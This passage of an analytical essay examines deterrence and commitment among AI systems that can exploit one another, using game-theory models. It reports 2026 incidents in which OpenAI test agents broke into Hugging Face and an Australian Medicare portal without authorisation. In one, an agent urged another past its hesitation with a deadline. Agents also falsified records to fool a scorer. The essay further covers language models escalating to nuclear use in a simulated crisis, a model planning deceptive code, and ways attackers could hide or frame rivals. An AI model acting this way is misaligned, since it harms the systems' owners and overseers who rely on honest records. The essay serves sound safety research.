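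With cyberattacks, an attacker might not need to physically destroy every weapon. But Fearon expects disabling communications to work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up by other means. States could also isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks and supplement encryption with paper tables of random codes.

He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder. An opponent could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle a small bomb into the country. He notes that people smuggle huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

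Fearon allows that war remains possible under nuclear deterrence. He compares conflict without it to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict under it to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. He also allows that AI could weaken states' current ability to retaliate after a first strike, and that their efforts to restore it could be dangerous. But he thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, because a leader could almost never be confident enough of success to think it worth the risk.

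Fearon's argument is strongest where human institutions with varied equipment control the weapons. He makes one explicit exception, for an AI that could take control of the minds of the people who command nuclear weapons, and admits he does not know what anyone could do about it. He regards such power over people as fanciful, but something like it is the starting assumption for AI systems that can never be made robust. Two nuclear states with advanced AI could therefore go on deterring each other, while the AI systems themselves could do so only if their means of retaliation were as varied and isolated as a nuclear arsenal.

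### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed proposal for deterrence in this field concerns the period before anyone has such systems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the regime of threatened sabotage between states mentioned in the first section.

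The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) could dominate every other state. To prevent this, rivals would sabotage any state's project to build it, perhaps first by secretly disrupting the training of its models, then by cyberattacks on its data centres, and as a last resort by bombing them. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate the others.

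Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the proposal against its critics, consider such sabotage feasible. Leading AI projects need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They want states to turn this vulnerability into a stable system by agreeing on which projects are intolerable, setting out a ladder of increasingly severe responses, and letting one another verify what they are building. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation.

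Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival from finishing a project, whereas a nuclear power, or an AI system with a second strike, threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. This makes MAIM's threat milder. Suppose dominance is worth 100 and the project costs 20. If sabotage only destroys the project, a state should go ahead unless the sabotage has at least an 80% chance of working. If the saboteurs also imposed a punishment of 100 whenever they succeeded, a 40% chance would be enough to deter the state.

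Critics have objected to this mildness. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the argument of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would force that state to spend heavily on protection and could push it towards less dangerous methods. If the state ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions. All this could slow a race but would not deter it, and what happens after the last warning remains open.

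Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim's retaliatory forces are very likely to survive and succeed. A state that builds AI in many small steps never crosses such an obvious line, its rivals may not see what it is doing, and a bombed data centre can be rebuilt elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether states would carry out the threatened sabotage. China might be deterred from attacking an American data centre because it would risk war with a nuclear power.

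Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this comparison is irrelevant. They argue that under MAIM, states act before the rival has the weapon, so they do not need a second strike. The prospect of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss, so MAIM does not depend on attribution either. Their proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also expect states to come to regard a bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

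The reply is convincing about the second strike, but less so about whether the threat is credible, because a state that plans to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival must still accept the risk of escalation. Until attitudes change, the rival could reasonably think the threat is a bluff.

Much of the remaining dispute is about speed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, another critic, David Abecassis, worries that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. They answer that most projections say the process would take months to years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment will justify an attack and no state will suddenly be able to dominate the rest. MAIM works best if progress is fast enough to frighten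 rivals but slow enough for them to notice it and act.

Mazarr also objects that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear peace, which rested on each side's inability to disarm the other. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse, hide and protect the facilities those projects depend on. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making a country's AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race between heavily protected projects would cause panic.

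The two camps disagree about protection because they want to deter different acts. Protecting a project defeats a threat meant to stop a state from building it, but when the aim is to stop one party from attacking another, protection lowers π and strengthens the peace. Systems that nobody can make robust would stay vulnerable to sabotage even if no treaty kept them that way. They would struggle to protect enough of themselves to retaliate after an attack, which is the problem Mazarr's proposal addresses.

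## How deterrence among AI systems could fail

A victim whose weapons survive an attack still has to find out who attacked it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that deterrence among exploitable systems is unstable because, as in information security, attribution is notoriously difficult and almost anyone can become an attacker. Nuclear powers have less trouble with these problems because there are few of them and a missile's launch site usually identifies its owner. The paper does not take the argument further, but the deterrence model from the last section can include both causes of instability, as well as accidents, which the paper does not discuss.

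### Knowing whom to hit

Let a be the probability that the victim identifies its attacker. The attacker now suffers the damage D only if the victim can still retaliate and also picks the right target, so a lone attack does not pay if

(1 − π)aD ≥ 2

If π is 0.5 and D is 10, then a must be at least 0.4. If π rises to 0.7 and D stays at 10, then a must be at least 0.67, and if π rises to 0.8, even perfect attribution is only just enough.

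This still assumes that nobody punishes a peaceful party. Let b be the probability that a party which has attacked no one suffers retaliation anyway, because a victim blames it for someone else's attack or for one that never happened. Restraint is then worth 3 − bD, and the condition becomes

((1 − π)a − b)D ≥ 2

If b is 0.1, a must be at least 0.6 instead of 0.4. A threat deters only to the extent that attacking makes punishment more likely, so a party that expects to be blamed whatever it does has little reason to hold back.

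### Hiding behind the usual suspect

One party's bad reputation can make the others more likely to attack, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and chooses whether to use it. The defender then sees an imperfect signal, such as the style of some malicious code or the location of a server, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough who attacked.

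Suppose one of two AI systems, A or B, has attacked a third, C. When C investigates an attack, it identifies the right attacker 80% of the time, and it retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure. If A and B attack equally often, then when C concludes that B attacked, it is right 80% of the time, so it retaliates.

Now suppose A attacks four times as often as B. Of every 25 attacks, 20 are A's and 5 are B's. C wrongly blames B for 4 of A's attacks and correctly blames B for 4 of B's. A finding against B is now right only half the time, even though C's investigations are as accurate as before, so C does not retaliate. B runs no risk of retaliation until it attacks three quarters as often as A. In the full model, B's extra attacks then make A less suspect, and A becomes more aggressive too.

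Attribution problems raise the general level of attacks, but they do not create the kind of spiral that Schelling feared between two nervous rivals. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how the attackers compare with one another. If all of them double their attacks, each is at least as suspect as before.

An attacker can also hide its identity by imitating someone else. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate parties that are already aggressive, and parties whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Imitation might be especially easy among AI systems. If ten owners run copies of the same AI model, an investigator who identifies the model still doesn't know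 whose copy attacked.

Better detection, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, the United States watches for signs of a North Korean attack. These signs appear 75% of the time when there has been an attack and 25% of the time when there hasn't. North Korea would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time.

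The Americans then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. It appears in a quarter of attacks and proves that North Korea was responsible. Half of attacks still produce only the old signs. When the old signs appear without the snippet, the Americans now have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less often. As a result, North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

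Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to trace. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can identify the attackers correctly. Missing an attack is better for deterrence than noticing it and suspecting the wrong party, because the false lead would make the defender less sure of its other findings.

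In this model, the defender always survives to retaliate and always wants to punish a party it knows to be guilty. AI systems that can disarm one another may be unable to retaliate, or may gain nothing by doing so, and the difficulty of attribution would add to these problems.

### Two attacks traced in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity by its agents, but it saw no sign at first of a link to Hugging Face. The two companies found the connection when they compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI publicly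 admitted its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

It therefore took a week from the end of the intrusion to trace it to its source. If Hugging Face had accused OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith. States usually know whether they have launched a missile, but the owner of an AI system may not know what the system has done, so even an honest denial is weak evidence of innocence.

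The week might have been much longer if the companies had not cooperated. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. An owner at war with the victim would have no reason to share what it found.

Attackers may also tamper with the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents it studied did extensive research on falsifying their own records. About 7% of the evaluated records contained falsified passages, all of them small. The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer, but a system that wanted to escape retaliation could use the same skill to hide an attack or frame a rival.

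The incident is evidence about attribution, but not about whether AI systems would exploit one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, dividing up the work and sharing what they found. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

In the other case, the victim did not notice the attack. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The Australian government learned of it 84 days after the breach, on 10 September, from an email to a public inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government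 health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and a more destructive attack would probably have been easier to notice.

Two cases from one company cannot provide a value for a. In both, OpenAI found the source by investigating its own agents, which an attacker with something to hide would not have done. Attacks that no one noticed cannot be counted, and no one tried to frame a third party in either case. Investigators had little experience with attacks of this kind, though, and may become faster.

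Delay weakens deterrence even if the victim identifies the right culprit. If retaliation comes t rounds after the attack, and the attacker values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, the punishment counts for only δ^t × D when the attacker decides whether to attack. Suppose π is 0.5, D is 10, a is 0.8 and δ is 0.9. Retaliation then deters if it comes within six rounds, but not if it takes seven. A round between AI systems might last minutes, in which case a week's delay could span thousands of rounds. The attacker could also use the delay to find and destroy whatever its victim has left.

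### What cheap entry adds

Every additional party that might have carried out an attack makes attribution harder. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered intrusions into its computer networks. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the department sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues use the case as an example of misidentification, but it also shows that amateurs can bring two states closer to war if their attack looks like the work of a state that might start one.

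New parties may also have little to lose. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because it has no vulnerable technology sector for an enemy to attack in return. An AI system consisting of a few hidden copies on rented computers would have even less to lose. If retaliation can do only 3 units of damage to an attacker, it cannot deter the attack at a π of 0.5, even if a is 1, because 0.5 × 3 is less than 2.

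The chance that at least one party cannot be deterred grows quickly with the number of parties. If each has an independent 5% chance of being impossible to deter, the chance that a group contains at least one is 40% for ten parties and 92% for fifty. One such party could weaken deterrence even between parties that have a great deal to lose, because their attacks could be blamed on it. Knowing that there are more players may also make systems more aggressive, as it did when Chupilkin added a third agent to his games.

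It is uncertain how expensive entry will be. Gleave's observation is about cyberattacks today, whereas the most advanced AI systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars, so only a few parties may ever be able to disarm a leading system. But a weaker party can still cause false alarms and confuse investigators, and the cost of matching any given level of ability may fall. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. If they do, the barrier to entry will be low for attacks of that kind, though perhaps not for attacks on the strongest systems of the day.

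### Accidents

Deterrence can break down even if every party wants peace and knows who the others are. A system may mistake a fault for an attack, or launch an attack that nobody intended. Even a small risk of this adds up over time. If the chance of a breakdown is 1% each year, the chance that peace lasts a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

More systems mean more pairs in which deterrence could fail. Two systems form one pair, ten form 45, and twenty form 190. Suppose that each pair has a 0.1% chance of a breakdown per year. A single pair then has about a 10% chance of a breakdown in a century. If the pairs are independent, ten systems have about a 4.4% chance of at least one breakdown in a single year (1 − 0.999^45) and a 50% chance within about 15 years. With twenty systems, the yearly chance is about 17%.

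The pairs would probably not be independent. Many systems might run the same monitoring software, so one bug could cause false alarms in all of them at once. If breakdowns always happened together, the yearly chance of at least one would be only 0.1%, but all 45 pairs would then be at war. If they never happened together, the chance would be 4.5%, barely more than if the pairs were independent. For a given risk per pair, shared causes therefore make breakdowns rarer but larger. But the risk per pair could be higher with more systems, since a war between two of them might alarm the other eight.

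The risk could also change over time. If it started at 1% a year and halved every ten years because systems learned from near misses, the chance of a breakdown within a century would be about 18% instead of 63%. All these rates are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Even for nuclear weapons, the record is short and contains no nuclear war between two nuclear powers from which to estimate a rate.

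Faster decisions can let more false alarms become wars. Suppose a system has ten false alarms a year, and someone has a 99.9% chance of correcting each one before the system retaliates. The yearly chance of a mistaken attack is then about 1%. If faster decisions reduce the chance of correction to 99%, that yearly chance rises to almost 10%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this pressure among states. Military AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis, and weaker states that are falling behind may be tempted to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction.

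AI systems could push one another to act much faster than humans do. According to OpenAI, one agent in the Hugging Face attack paused because it was unsure whether it should run unauthorised code on another company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Human investigators took days to learn that this was happening.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

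In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how current language models behave when they face threats and accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

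Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

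Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible, whereas deterrence theory predicts that credible threats restrain opponents. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models, but 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes it as apparently passive in the open-ended games and willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. This resembles the effect of a known last round, and suggests that a system that looks peaceful may stay so only while it believes it has time.

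The simulation had only two players, so neither had to work out who had attacked. This excluded both of Gleave's causes of instability, difficult attribution and easy entry, but the models escalated anyway. That would be strong evidence that deterrence among AI systems is fragile if the models had faced the same choices those systems would face, but there are several reasons to doubt that they did.

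The most important limitation is that every game had a winner. Most ended in a knockout, and the balance of status between the two players decided the rest. Players could not win by keeping a long peace that left both sides well off, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve. The models also had nothing real to lose, and they were playing the roles of human leaders, one of whom the instructions described as tolerant of risk. They may have imitated the way people write about nuclear crises. Payne notes that earlier research found language models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis, and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

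The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2's rates were none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. The results show that some language models can escalate despite credible threats, but not how often advanced AI systems would do so if their own survival were at stake.

### What could steady deterrence

Better forensics would help most if they reduced false alarms or reliably tied attacks to particular systems. Owners could keep records of their systems' actions where the systems cannot alter them, which would make an honest owner's denial more credible. Rivals could also arrange in advance to compare evidence after an attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence after an attack without a prior arrangement. Sensors that only detect more attacks, without identifying the attackers, would help less and could do harm.

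Heavier threats are an alternative to better forensics, but a dangerous one. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always reduces attacks. But heavier retaliation also does more damage when it is mistaken. Suppose π is 0.5 and a peaceful party has a 10% chance of suffering retaliation by mistake in each round. Raising D from 10 to 100 lowers the value of a needed for deterrence from 0.6 to 0.24. But it also lowers the average payoff from mutual restraint from 2 to −7, which is worse than the payoff of 1 that each party would get from mutual exploitation.

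A defender can do better by committing in advance to how it will respond to different kinds of evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that such a commitment makes every attacker less aggressive. The defender should usually commit to retaliating more firmly than it would choose to after an attack, but sometimes less firmly when the evidence is particularly ambiguous. It should also concentrate on the attackers that respond most to threats, which may not be the most aggressive. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for a general audience by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, warns the United States against focusing only on China and Russia and responding forcefully to every cyberattack, because this would tempt other adversaries and risk retaliation against the wrong party.

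Slower responses leave time to correct false alarms and find the real attacker. Suppose again that π is 0.5, D is 10 and δ is 0.9. If an immediate response hits the right party only 30% of the time, the attacker can expect to lose 1.5, which is too little to deter it. If waiting four rounds raises that chance, a, to 0.8, the expected loss rises to about 2.6, which is enough to deter it. But if the wait also gives the attacker time to raise π to 0.7, the expected loss falls back to about 1.6. Only a system whose means of retaliation are well protected can safely wait, so the protection that lowers π also makes accidents less likely.

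Reducing the number of systems would make attribution easier and accidents less likely. Investigators would have fewer suspects. Five systems also form only 10 pairs, compared with 45 for ten systems, which would lower the yearly chance of a breakdown in the earlier example from 4.4% to 1%. But the leading systems could keep the number low only by preventing others from joining them, and any system they tried to exclude would have a reason to hide.

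## How AI systems could bind themselves not to exploit one another

Under deterrence, AI systems are still tempted to exploit one another, but threats are meant to outweigh the temptation. An agreement could remove the temptation, but only if the parties can do more than make promises.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are about to play the game in the payoff table once, and each promises not to exploit the other. The promises don't change the payoffs, so each system still does better by exploiting, whatever the other does, and both can work this out in advance.

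A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future actions that others can see and rely on. An unconditional commitment fails because if A visibly makes itself unable to exploit B, B can safely exploit A and get 5 instead of 3. A therefore has to make its restraint conditional on B being bound too. B then gets 3 if it accepts the same restriction and at most 1 if it refuses.

But this condition is circular, because what A does depends on what B does, which depends on what A does. Game theorists have found several ways to resolve this, all of which use programs that can examine one another.

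### Programs that read one another

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the others and outputs an action, here restraint or exploitation, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player can gain by changing only its own program.

Moshe Tennenholtz defined this equilibrium in 2004, using programs that compare their own text with the other program's. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call the prisoner's dilemma version CliqueBot. It does not exploit the other program if the two are identical, and exploits it otherwise. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's CliqueBot exploits A, so A gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual restraint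 is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

CliqueBot responds to the other program's code before anyone has attacked, whereas in the repeated game the victim had to survive an attack to punish it. Restraint can therefore be stable at any disarming probability π, even if every attack disarms its victim, and nobody has to trace an attack to its source.

Mutual exploitation is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always exploits, A can do no better than exploit in return. Program games therefore allow the parties to avoid mutual exploitation, but do not guarantee that they will.

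CliqueBot is also fragile. If two developers write it independently and one adds a blank line, the two programs will exploit each other. Rivals could agree on an exact text, but systems with permanent weaknesses need frequent repairs, and repairing one system would suspend the agreement until the other had made the same change. It would also be unwise for two AI systems to become identical, because one exploit would then work on both.

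### Restraint by proof

A more robust program would ignore how the other program is written and ask what it will do. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced in 2014, restrains itself only if it can prove that the other program will restrain itself too. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, express the rule as a formula, which in words is

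FairBot restrains itself ⇔ □(the other program restrains itself towards FairBot)

The symbol □ means "there is a proof that". When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof about the other, and the other's behaviour depends on whether it finds a proof about the first. One might expect both to find no proof and so exploit each other.

The AI systems restrain themselves because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system can also prove the statement itself. A formal system can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can prove that statement anyway, which is surprising because one would expect it to be able to do so for any statement.

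Let R be the statement that both FairBots restrain themselves. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that R has a proof. Each FairBot will find it and restrain itself, so R is true.
2. Anyone who reads the two programs can see this, and the formal system can prove it. The system can therefore prove "if R is provable, then R is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove R.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and restrains itself.

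No real computer can search through all possible proofs. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, Dennis and Russell applied it in 2022 to DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", where to defect is to exploit and to cooperate is to restrain oneself. DupocBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that the other program will restrain itself, and exploits that program if there is none. Two copies of DupocBot restrain themselves if k is large enough.

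Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized this theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The results confirm that no program can exploit DupocBot, whatever k is, because DupocBot restrains itself only after finding a proof that the other program will too, and the formal system proves only true statements. DupocBot also restrains itself towards a copy of itself and towards a program that always restrains itself, provided k is above some threshold in each case. The proofs don't establish how large these thresholds are.

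Duclaux and his co-authors also found that small changes to such a program can reverse its behaviour. CupodBot restrains itself unless it finds a proof that the other program will exploit it. Two copies of CupodBot exploit each other, because Löb's theorem makes mutual exploitation provable, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. When CupodBot meets DupocBot, it restrains itself and DupocBot exploits it, which settled a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open. The formalization also showed that one of Critch and colleagues' published examples was wrong, since a program they expected to restrain itself towards a harmless partner exploits every partner.

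Of the 78 possible pairings of the formalization's twelve main programs, 69 now have a proven outcome. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's proof search with the same limit will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic. All of these results are for two players, and they come from reasoning about the programs rather than running them, because searching every proof of up to k symbols is possible in principle but impractical.

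According to Lin and colleagues, a further obstacle is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. DupocBot exploits its partner whenever it finds no proof that the partner will cooperate, so this limit does not make it easier to exploit. But it will also exploit a partner that would have cooperated, if it cannot prove this from the partner's code. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be impossible, and the most capable AI systems today are large neural networks.

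### Restraint by simulation

A program can also predict another program's action by running it. But if A's program runs B's, which runs A's, this could go on forever. Caspar Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot, from 2019, avoids this by sometimes skipping the prediction. With a small probability ε, it refrains from exploiting the other program without running it. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as the input and takes the same action.

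When two copies of the program meet, one of the nested simulations eventually restrains itself without simulating its opponent. The program that ran this simulation makes the same choice, and so does every program further up the chain, so both players always restrain themselves and get 3. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

Against this program, one that always exploits gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is

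5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

When ε is at most 0.5, this is no more than 3, so restraint is stable against constant exploitation.

Occasional exploitation is harder to prevent. Suppose a program restrains itself with probability r, whether it is in a simulation or in the real game. εGroundedFairBot then restrains itself with probability ε + (1 − ε)r, and the other program's average payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)r − (1 − ε)r²

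If ε is 0.4, a program that always exploits gets 2.6, but one that exploits 20% of the time gets 3.016, slightly more than one that never exploits. Never exploiting is the best reply only if ε is at most one third. This limitation matters little in practice because the designer can choose a small ε, though that makes the chains of simulations longer.

Cooper and colleagues interpret these simulations as an imaginary repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The value of the next round, δ in the earlier calculations, is then 1 − ε. This makes 1 + 4ε equal to 5 − 4δ, the payoff a party could expect from exploiting and then facing permanent punishment. The limit of one third is stricter than 0.5 because εGroundedFairBot looks back only one step, so it punishes a single act of exploitation less severely than permanent punishment would.

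Simulation works even if nobody understands the other program, so it suits neural networks better than proof does. But it is risky for both sides when AI systems can exploit one another. The system running its rival's code would have to isolate it, and the rival would have to hand over a working copy that could be used to practise attacks, as the Go adversary did with KataGo.

### More than two parties

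εGroundedFairBot does not work well with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With an ε of 0.1, that is 1.8, so the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations on average, and the process might never end.

A program could simulate just one of the other two, chosen at random, but then it may face the attribution problem again and not know whom to punish. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, two of three players can each either add 3 to everyone's payoff or take 8 for themselves. The third player can only move 3 units from one of the two to the other. If both contribute, everyone gets 6. A player that takes the 8 while the other contributes gets 11, or 8 if the third player punishes it. Its payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if the other contributor also stops contributing and takes the 8.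 So if the third player simulates one of them and sees it take the 8, that player may be the culprit or may be punishing the culprit.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as its round in the imaginary game. In round zero, it acts without simulating the others. In a later round, it simulates every program in all the earlier rounds by removing numbers from the start of the sequence. This gives it the full history, including which program exploited first. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are being simulated, and the process always ends because each simulation is in an earlier round than the program that started it.

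This takes a lot of computation if every program repeats every calculation. With three players, a program in round nine would start 262,143 runs in total, although most are duplicates whose results it might be able to store.

With shared random numbers, programs that simulate one another can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Simulation still works in games like their example, where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Conflicts between AI systems may not be like this, because two systems attacking at once can do far more damage than the same two attacks made separately.

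### Too many possible agreements

Tennenholtz's result for programs that compare text is a folk theorem, which in game theory means a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes is possible in equilibrium. For any number of players, a program equilibrium can produce any set of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, as long as no player gets less than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In the payoff table, that minimum is 1, since a party that exploits always gets at least 1.

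Suppose A always restrains itself and B exploits A 60% of the time. A then gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, while B gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. This can be an equilibrium if each program carries out its part only when the other program is the agreed one, and exploits otherwise. A would prefer equal terms, but it gets at most 1 if it alone changes its program, and B has no reason to change its own.

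Duclaux and colleagues also credit *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2010) with developing games of this kind to model commitments by human institutions as well as by software. A company's bylaws or a country's constitution can serve as the program if others can read it and it actually determines what the company or country does.

The folk theorem shows that the parties can reach an agreement, including a fair one, but it does not determine which agreement they will reach. A party can also use commitments as threats. If A commits first, using a program that exploits B unless B accepts the worse share, B's best reply is to accept.

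Simulations can suggest which equilibrium a population might drift towards. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full mutual restraint, although mutual exploitation was also an equilibrium. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full mutual restraint. This is hopeful, but the researchers chose which programs could compete, and the programs could not invent new strategies. The game also had only two actions, so a program could not demand a larger share as B does above.

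### Programs written by language models

Besides proofs and simulations, a program can be examined by a language model that reads the code and judges what it will do, as a human programmer would. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well current models read and write programs for such games.

To test whether AI models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code, researchers collected 239 programs that play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names from the code, and 84% after they also scrambled all the other names.

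For the writing test, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play matches of ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each match, they could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Each of the ten runs had ten matches. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to mislead the opponent if it helped them.

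Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report average payoffs for these matches, but not how often the programs refrained from exploitation. In general, all three types did best against cooperative opponents. The other two types only moderately exploited the cooperative type, and the deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged each program's aim and identified attempted exploitation most often in the deceptive type. That type was also the only one that regularly used feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead.

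The most detailed example of attempted deception comes from a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid. One agent wrote a plan to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. It planned to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and never to mention the prediction in the code. The finished program gave its scoring function a bland name, as planned, but had no decoy, so a careful reader could have seen what it did.

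The experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium itself. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly copied the opponent's previous move. Because each match had ten rounds, they could retaliate in later rounds and had little need to read the opponent's code. A single-round match would have been a better test.

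In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told two copies of DeepSeek-V3, which could not coordinate beforehand, to write programs that restrain themselves if the opponent's code seems similar enough to their own. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs restrained themselves in 85.5% of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual restraint. This shows that a less fragile version of CliqueBot is possible, but not that language models are inclined to restrain themselves, because the instructions asked for conditional cooperation and suggested starting cooperatively.

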